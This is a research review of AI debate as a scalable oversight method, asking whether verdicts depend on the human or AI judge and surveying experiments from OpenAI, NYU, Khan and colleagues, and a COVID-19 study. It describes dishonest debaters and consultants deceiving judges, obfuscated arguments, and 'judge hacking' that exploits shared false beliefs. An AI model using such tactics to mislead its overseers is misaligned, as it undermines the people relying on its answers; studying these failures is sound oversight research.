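# Human Judges in AI Debate: Does the Verdict Depend on Who Judges?

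## What does the judge do in an AI debate, and why might it matter who judges?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers can treat the verdict as the answer to the question, or use it to reward the two systems in training.

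Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which a less capable evaluator supervises a more capable AI system. Such methods are needed because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In a debate, for example, a judge who would never find the flaw in a long legal argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

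### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge sees the whole exchange and names a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. In training, the same model can play both sides, and the verdict supplies the reward. The trained model can then answer questions without holding a debate each time.

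Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, without listing every consideration for and against the two places. The hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the point on which the answer depends.

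In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one instead. This guarantees a dispute and lets the experimenters check the verdict against the ground truth, the correct answer that they know and the judge does not.

Alternating turns can favour one side regardless of the merits of its arguments. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous turns as one remedy, where both debaters write their statement for a round without seeing the other's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that judges lean towards the second speaker. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words, and the researchers produced each debate in two versions with the arguments in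 swapped order. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements, then alternating turns.

Some researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this technique from debate with a judge, which is the only kind this report covers.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

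Experimenters test what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In their version, the adviser can write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument under both protocols.

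If the adviser were right more often than wrong, the judge would have a reason to trust it before hearing its argument. When it is right half the time, the judge starts from the same position as in a debate between one true and one false answer. Michael and colleagues also intend consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a knowledgeable system argues for a falsehood and one person has to notice without help.

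The even split between right and wrong advice has a drawback. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, grant that it lets an experiment study both kinds of advice with equal statistical power, and that a judge who always defers will do badly. But they worry about judges who stop checking because they know the system is usually right, and advice that is wrong half the time cannot create that habit. Open consultancy, a variant in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend, comes closer to that situation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests open versions of both consultancy and debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation with the same structure as consultancy.

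### Judges who read and judges who take part

Some judges read a debate without taking part in it. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, each judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read one finished debate, and then answered again. The debaters never learned what the judge believed.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges much more to do. Each judge began by stating a probability for each answer. After every round the judge could question the debaters, tell them how the argument looked so far, and update the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to stop. A judge's score was

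$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42; one who ends at 20% scores about −2.42. The logarithm makes honest reporting the best policy, and the small penalty discourages endless questioning.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes both plain debates and interactive ones, in which the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round. Being able to ask questions may affect how well judges do. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attribute getting more favourable results than an earlier study partly to letting the judge ask questions, along with holding longer debates and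 giving the judge no access to the source text.

Whether judges can interact with the debaters also affects what an experiment can show about judges. If a hundred people read the same finished transcript, any difference in their verdicts must come from the people or from chance. Interactive judges help to write the transcript, so two judges given the same question will soon be reading different debates because they asked different things or stopped at different points. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or straight after switching sides. A study that gave judges finished transcripts could not have found this behavior.

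### A claim about judges as well as arguments

Irving and colleagues base the method on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". False positions may be hard to defend because each falsehood has to fit with everything else that is true, and an opponent needs to find only one place where it does not. But a refutation helps the opponent win only if the judge recognises it as one. The requirement, as Recchia and colleagues state it, is that truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

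The mathematics behind the proposal has the same dependence built in. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast procedure $H$ that outputs 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins on question $q$ if

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if some opening statement $x$ satisfies $H$ whatever reply $y$ the opponent makes. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". With enough rounds, perfect play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory), which computer scientists believe to be far larger than the class $H$ could settle alone. This is a striking result, but the proof begins with a problem and then chooses an $H$ that suits it. A human judge arrives with whatever $H$ he or she happens to have. Change $H$ and the same two statements can produce a different winner.

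Their one machine experiment shows how a debater can exploit a flawed $H$. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier was 59.4% accurate on six random pixels. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels had no obvious pattern, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, and a black pixel is the best evidence that a digit is not an 8. Even so, the dishonest debater chose its moves by simulating this particular classifier's reactions, and it found where the classifier was weak. A classifier with other weaknesses would presumably have been fooled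 by other lies.

Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will show belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. If Bob's best reply depends on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects, Bob loses. Irving and colleagues also think human judges may find one of the rules unintuitive: a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. A judge may be tempted to keep believing a debater's moving point after that debater's other point has turned out to be misleading. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, concedes that humans "might simply be poor judges".

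The central claim may therefore hold for some kinds of judges and questions but not others. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that only experiments on people can settle uncertainties of this sort.

### Correct, moved or impressed

A study can measure a judge's response to a debate in at least three ways, and studies do not all use the same one. It can record whether the verdict matches the ground truth. It can record how far the judge's view moved between the start and the end, which measures how persuasive the arguments were to that judge. It can also ask how good the judge thought each argument was, which gives the judge's opinion of argument quality. Measuring argument quality itself, meaning how well an argument supports its conclusion, requires a standard that does not depend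 on the judge's reaction.

An invented case shows how these come apart. The question is whether a new bus lane shortened journeys on a busy road, and the correct answer is no. The "yes" debater points out that the average trip fell from 24 minutes to 20 after the lane opened. The "no" debater replies that the bus company removed two stops in the same month, and that buses on a parallel road, which also lost two stops but gained no lane, sped up by four minutes as well. The "yes" debater answers only that the parallel road is quieter. Three judges read this transcript:

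| Judge | Belief in "no" before | Belief in "no" after | Verdict | Change in log-odds | Rating of the "no" case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 95% | no (correct) | +0.75 | 9 out of 10 |
| Omar | 25% | 60% | no (correct) | +1.50 | 5 out of 10 |
| Lena | 10% | 33% | yes (wrong) | +1.50 | 9 out of 10 |

Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, put movements from different starting points on one scale. Ruth and Omar gave the same verdict, but the debate moved Omar twice as far as Ruth, although he thought less of the argument because one comparison road seemed like weak evidence to him. Omar and Lena moved by exactly the same amount but ended on opposite sides because Lena started further from the correct answer. She reached the wrong verdict even though she thought as highly of the argument as Ruth did.

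Recchia and colleagues separated some of these quantities in the hypotheses they registered before their main experiment. They planned to compare the number of correct answers, participants' final log-odds on the correct answer, and the change in those log-odds from first to last. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes a similar distinction in theory. It proposes grading a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is, which makes sense only if being persuasive and being right are different things.

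The choice of questions affects how much an experiment can show about whether the verdict depends on who judges. Michael and colleagues used questions about little-known science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, a set-up known as information asymmetry. Judges knew almost nothing relevant beforehand, and in 91% of debates their starting probability was between 45% and 55%. This is a clean way to test whether debate conveys information, but it leaves almost no judges in the sample who already leaned towards one answer. Carro and colleagues instead chose real scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half their judges to start with a false general belief.

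### Evaluator dependence

Evaluator dependence is the extent to which the verdict on the same transcript changes with the judge. If a share $p$ of a large pool of judges sides with one debater, two judges drawn at random will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is zero when the pool is unanimous and one half when it splits evenly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) finds the effect in AI judges too, where scores for the same responses can change when a different model evaluates them.

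Judges sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with who they are. A tired reader might skip a line, or a judge who is close to 50% confident might have decided differently on another day. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, models a human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. If the right answer is the most likely one, asking the question enough times will reveal it. But repetition only confirms the mistake when the judge is systematically wrong, so the protocol then has to reach the truth through a different question.

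If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. If all three err on the same 30% of questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and three hundred judges with the same errors would do no better. Such judges never disagree, so their evaluator dependence is zero despite their errors. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence of accuracy until one knows why they agree. Real panels usually lie between these two cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that eleven AI judges on one benchmark carried about as much information as 3.8 independent ones.

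One group of judges can also share an error that another group doesn't make. In an example from Carro and colleagues, a person who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact there was an existing market to restrict. If all the judges share the false belief, the mistake looks like consensus, but in a mixed pool it appears as evaluator dependence, meaning that the verdict depends on who judges. If the verdict is also a training reward, chance errors favour neither side for long, whereas a debater gains every time it appeals to a shared false belief. Carro and colleagues call exploiting such biases judge hacking.

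## Do people judge more accurately after reading a debate?

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether honest debaters have an advantage with human judges. OpenAI ran such experiments in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges, and found the debates unreliable. Later experiments found gains over unaided guessing that ranged from zero to 28 percentage points. Differences in how much the judges could see for themselves probably explain much of that range.

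### OpenAI's physics debates

*Writeup*, a 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments whose design changed several times. At first, debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge the transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with that of judges who saw only the question and judges who read a single explanation of the right or wrong answer. But crowd workers tended to rush, so the team switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

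Barnes and colleagues then stopped comparing results with baselines and set a stricter target. Judges had to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The team wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a protocol could beat a baseline by a few points without providing one.

Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

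Dishonest debaters avoided losing by ignoring awkward questions or pretending not to understand them, and they often got the judge to think about the problem in a misleading framework where each of their claims was true. The team responded with a more rigid format. Each debater supported a claim with a few short sub-claims, and the opponent raised objections. The next round dealt with only one disputed objection, so by the end the judge had a single narrow claim to decide.

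Ambiguity caused problems in this format. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but no water has to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking, and the honest debater often could not explain the switch within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

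The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be more useful. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever step that answer makes false, and if its answers conflict, the honest debater shows them to the judge. An AI system is easy to copy, but human debaters had to imitate this by replaying earlier rounds in good faith. In the idealised mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends what can be settled from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues also found it promising in several practical examples.

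Their rules required judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. Looking for one lie is easier than weighing two cases, and it presumably leaves less room for a judge's tastes. Michael and colleagues later dropped this rule because honest human debaters sometimes misread the evidence and say false things.

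### Arguments too large to check

The team found no fix for one problem, which Barnes named "obfuscated arguments" in a follow-up post, *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters know the conclusion is false and a few of the steps must be flawed, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the rules treat an argument as sound if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

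Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not solve this, because many sound arguments are also long. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and an expert thinks each step is 99% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the expert would put the chance that every step is right at $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. That estimate is the same whether the argument is sound or has a single hidden error. An opponent who challenges one step at random has a 1% chance of finding that error.

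Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might not recognise a good refutation. Here the debater has no refutation to give, so a more attentive judge would not help much. The verdict then depends on how the judge feels about long arguments in general. One judge might accept an argument that nobody has faulted, while another might reject it as suspiciously complicated, and the transcript would not show which was right.

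### Readers who could look at the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University (2022) turned from physics to reading comprehension, where answers can be checked against a text. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts from the story as evidence. The writers had good reason to deceive, since they earned 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose the right one.

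The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Each worker alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with extracts, and the story with extracts and arguments. No worker judged the same question in more than one version. In about half the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had thought it the best distractor. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the extracts added. Adding the arguments as well did not raise accuracy further; it was 71.7%.

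The arguments did affect the judges, though. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading. The 21 were no more or less accurate than the others. Workers who did well with only the story also tended to do well with the arguments (a correlation of 0.43), perhaps because they were better at searching a text quickly.

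One possible reason for the failure was that the writers had not answered each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore had ten writers add counter-arguments. They also tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain if they were unsure. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 21%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, between 13% and 14% of answers were wrong, both with and without arguments.

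Parrish and colleagues also had two people rate the quality of a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10. The arguments for correct answers scored higher on average, but reading the arguments still did not make judges more accurate. The judges may not have noticed the difference in quality, or they may have noticed it but learned nothing from it that they had not already found in the story.

### Hiding the story from the judge

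Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but let judges see only what the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people: twelve members of the university's debating team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. All of them both debated and judged. They learned the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so they became far more practised than ordinary members of the public.

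Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. The main weakness of consultancy was that dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have good reason to supply.

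The advantage disappeared when GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 gave much less evidence than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Comparing debate with consultancy is a weak test of debate when the consultant is this bad at deception.

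The AI comparison is also too small to show that the two protocols perform equally well. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the margin of error on the difference is 12 to 13 points, which is just about wide enough to include a real advantage for debate as large as the one with human debaters.

### What a perfect record can show

Some judges in this experiment were more accurate than others. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in every one, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This looks like strong evidence that the verdict depends on who judges.

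The two judges' perfect records would be strong evidence of unusual skill if the researchers had picked those judges in advance. Two people who are each right 84% of the time would get 36 out of 36 only about once in 500 attempts. But Michael and colleagues identified the two after seeing everyone's results, and someone in any group will have the best record. If nine judges with the same 84% accuracy had each judged about 17 debates, at least two would have perfect records by luck about 7.5% of the time. A perfect record also gives only a rough idea of a judge's accuracy, since someone who is right 85% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right.

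Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their sessions to estimate how much judges vary in skill under each protocol. Converted from log-odds to percentages, the estimates put a typical judge's accuracy in human debates at 86%, with 79% for a judge one standard deviation worse and 90% for a judge one standard deviation better. In AI consultancies, the same two judges would score 52% and 97%. These last two figures are very rough because they rest on only 76 sessions. Still, they suggest that the judge's skill matters much more when there is no opponent, because the judge alone has to think of the right questions.

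Some of this variation may come from differences between the debates rather than in how people evaluate arguments, since these judges could question the debaters and so each read a different debate. Of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in human debates, 38% involved a judge overlooking a clear argument from the honest debater, and 29% involved a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's false intuition. Only 8%, or two debates, involved a judge being persuaded by rhetoric or style.

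### Debaters chosen for their persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues ran a larger study in which all the debaters were AI models. They again used stories from QuALITY and hid them from the judges. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater aimed for about 100 words per round. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

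People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. That figure comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain over it is less exact than the 10-point gain over consultancy.

The experiment used a tool for checking quotations, much like the marking of word-for-word quotations in Michael and colleagues' experiment. When a debater quoted the story, the tool marked the quotation as verified only if it found an exact match in the text. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who could not see the real story would have no way to find out.

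The other was a method for making the debaters more persuasive. The debater, a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument. A preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo but without access to the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. This process never used the correct answers, so it did not directly favour true arguments over false ones. The method probably doesn't fully explain why AI debaters helped here when they had not before, because debate also beat consultancy in an early trial that used GPT-4 without selecting arguments.

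To see what persuasiveness did to accuracy, the researchers had 20 different AI debaters argue against one another before an AI judge. They gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have, so that debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

$$\bar\omega_1 = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two ratings. The debater in the human test had a rating of 141, which means it should beat an opponent rated zero about 69% of the time. Debaters did better when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. When two copies of the same debater faced each other, judges were more accurate if that debater was more persuasive. In consultancy the effect went the other way. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because the extra skill helped them more when they were wrong.

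These results could have depended on GPT-4-Turbo, which both selected the arguments and judged them. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the same debates to two other AI judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had played no part in the selection. The three judges rated the debaters differently, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate, but all three were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. When the researchers kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but used a different model to select the arguments, accuracy fell and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy became weaker. So only some of what persuades one judge also persuades another.

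There is less evidence on people. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, which fits the pattern. However, human judges had very similar results with two of those models, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues infer that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

The AI judges were also less accurate. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither. It favored longer arguments even when they were worse, its verdict could change when the two answers swapped places, and it was overconfident. The human judges were slightly underconfident. When the researchers excluded verdicts in which a human judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. High confidence was less reliable in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges who were at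 least 95% sure of a verdict were right only 88% of the time.

Human judges varied less in accuracy with debate than with consultancy, mainly because dishonest consultants fooled some judges much more easily than others. The study probably understates how much people differ, because Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of their 30 original judges, chosen partly for how well they agreed with one another. This let them select good judges without using the correct answers, but it also removed people who tended to see things differently. The remaining judges still did not all make mistakes on the same questions. Combining the verdicts of six judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to as much as 98%. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the gain comes from cancelling out judges' mistakes or from averaging over stronger and weaker debates on the same question.

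### What judges gain when they cannot see the story

The four reading experiments used similar questions and got very different results:

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
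| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | quotations only | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | quotations only | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the first two rows, judges who saw no arguments still saw extracts that the writers had selected. The one-turn figures cover the half of the questions described above.

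Later results count against two reasons Michael and colleagues gave for getting better results than the earlier studies: longer debates and questions from the judge. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Extra rounds did not help the AI judges in that study, and the strongest did about as well after one or two rounds as after more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found that an AI judge was equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates.

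This leaves information asymmetry as the most likely explanation. Judges who can't see the story start out close to guessing and depend on the debaters for every fact, while judges who can skim it have a decent chance of finding the answer alone and may learn little from a debater's quotation. The explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in their debaters and judges, and none of them showed the same debates to judges with and without the story.

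Much of any gain in accuracy may come from the evidence rather than the arguments. In the one-turn study, extracts from the story helped and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments were more useful to the side that was wrong. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey during the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

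Two opposing debaters volunteered evidence that the judges in these experiments often could not get from a dishonest consultant, however many questions they asked. But a judge who is shown the decisive passage has an easier job than one who must decide whether a piece of reasoning is sound. High accuracy on these questions is therefore only weak evidence that judges can recognise a good argument.

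Debates about stories also don't show how judges respond when they already hold views. Judges have no long-standing opinion about what an alien spaceship in an obscure story was trying to do, and no reason to resist a verified quotation about it. In a dispute about nuclear power, a judge may distrust the source of a quotation or read it as support for what they already think. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test debate on judges with strong existing views, and that it might work differently on political or ethical questions.

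OpenAI's physics problems came closer, since people have mistaken intuitions about them. Those debates were unreliable even with capable judges. But physics problems also offer no text to quote, so mistaken intuitions may not be why they were harder to judge.

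## Do a judge's beliefs and traits change which side persuades them?

Judges in the story-reading experiments had almost no opinion about the questions beforehand, but people do have opinions on most disputed questions. A judge's opinion could put them nearer to one side before the debate starts, or it could change how much the same arguments persuade them. Strong enough evidence should persuade a judge who only starts nearer the wrong side, but it may never persuade one who discounts unwelcome evidence.

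### Predicting whom an argument will persuade

Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used votes from Debate.org, a website where two users take turns arguing and other users vote on who did better. Many voters state their politics and religion on their profiles, so the researchers could compare how well a voter's ideology and the debaters' language each predicted the vote, and they found that ideology was the better predictor.

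*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a model from educational testing. Item response theory, which separates a question's difficulty from a pupil's ability in school tests, is used here to separate the speaker's effect on persuasion from the audience member's. On a debating task, the model's estimates for audience members corresponded to their political affiliation. Adding a term for an argument's general popularity also improved the predictions, which suggests that some features of style appeal to nearly everyone.

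This is direct evidence that the verdict depends on who judges, since voters with different politics reacted differently to the same debates. But most of these debates have no ground truth, so nobody can check which voters were right. People also choose which debates to read and vote on, and someone who votes for their own side may not have weighed the arguments at all.

Personality is another possible source of disagreement. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave 637 Mechanical Turk workers a ten-item personality test. Workers marked their view on a topic such as abortion or the death penalty on a slider from −5 to 5, read one text, and then marked their view again. The text was either a balanced professional summary or a short online forum reply that was very factual or very emotional.

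Across 5,185 responses, people who started within half a point of either end of the slider moved by 0.43 points on average, and everyone else moved by 0.51. The difference is small, but chance would rarely produce it in a sample this large. If the averages count movement in either direction, as they seem to, some of the movement comes from people not returning the slider to exactly the same place. The study had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so it can't show how much.

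Lukin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a person would move far towards "yes", far towards "no", or not much. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. With information about the person's starting view and the argument, the classifier was right 57% of the time for summaries, 49% for factual replies and 53% for emotional ones. Adding all five personality traits raised these figures to 58%, 50% and 56%.

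Personality therefore added between one and three points of accuracy. The improvement for emotional replies looks bigger on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Starting views probably look more informative than they are, because someone who starts at the "yes" end of a slider can make a large move only towards "no".

From these results, the paper concludes that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more easily convinced by emotional arguments, which goes further than the classifier can support. A trait that improves the classifier's predictions carries some information about how people respond, but the improvement doesn't show whether people with more of the trait change their views more or less. The experiment also used single short texts on policy and moral questions, with no opponent to reply. It gives some reason to expect personality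 to matter in AI debate, but shows little about how.

### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people who disagreed about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

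The judges decided whether claims were true or false, using 121 claims drawn from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking aerosols that carry bacteria and viruses. The study also includes claims about climate change, but only AI judges evaluated those. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. Judges could ask questions in either case.

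The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. They could cite web pages that the judge could not open, and the researchers deliberately included misinformation sites so that the false side had something to cite. Nobody told the debaters what the judge believed, so they could tailor their arguments only by reacting to the judge's questions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics.

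Debate raised accuracy about equally for both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. As a result, the gap between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy was about three times as large for mainstream judges (15.2 points) as for sceptics (4.7 points).

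The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could easily be chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2, but the caption of its main chart gives one below 0.01. The caption is probably a mistake, because a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 0.3. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues fitted a model to test whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs. They estimated that the advantage, measured in odds, was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges, but the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74 and so includes 1, which would mean no difference.

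### Who followed a misleading consultant

Much of the difference between debate and consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. Mainstream judges did this in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the pattern of switches did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. Accuracy hardly changed when the consultant agreed (60.0% to 61.3%) but fell when the consultant disagreed (62.8% to 58.7%). They suggest that disagreement often made judges resist, but in their data, judges who faced an opposing consultant switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of sessions. Accuracy fell because most of these judges had been right at first, so the consultant opposing them was usually wrong.

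Regrouping the same figures by whether the consultant was right shows where mainstream judges and sceptics differed:

| Consultant argued for | Mainstream judges who ended on the consultant's side | Sceptics who ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 93 of 108 (86%) | 90 of 110 (82%) |
| The false answer | 85 of 119 (71%) | 59 of 111 (53%) |

Sceptics were much less likely than mainstream judges to follow a misleading consultant, but only slightly less likely to follow a truthful one, so a general distrust of advisers seems unlikely to explain the difference on its own. Sceptics may have read more critically, or the misleading consultants may have cited the kind of source that mainstream judges tend to trust. Nobody predicted this pattern, and with only 34 people in each group, a few gullible mainstream judges could account for much of it.

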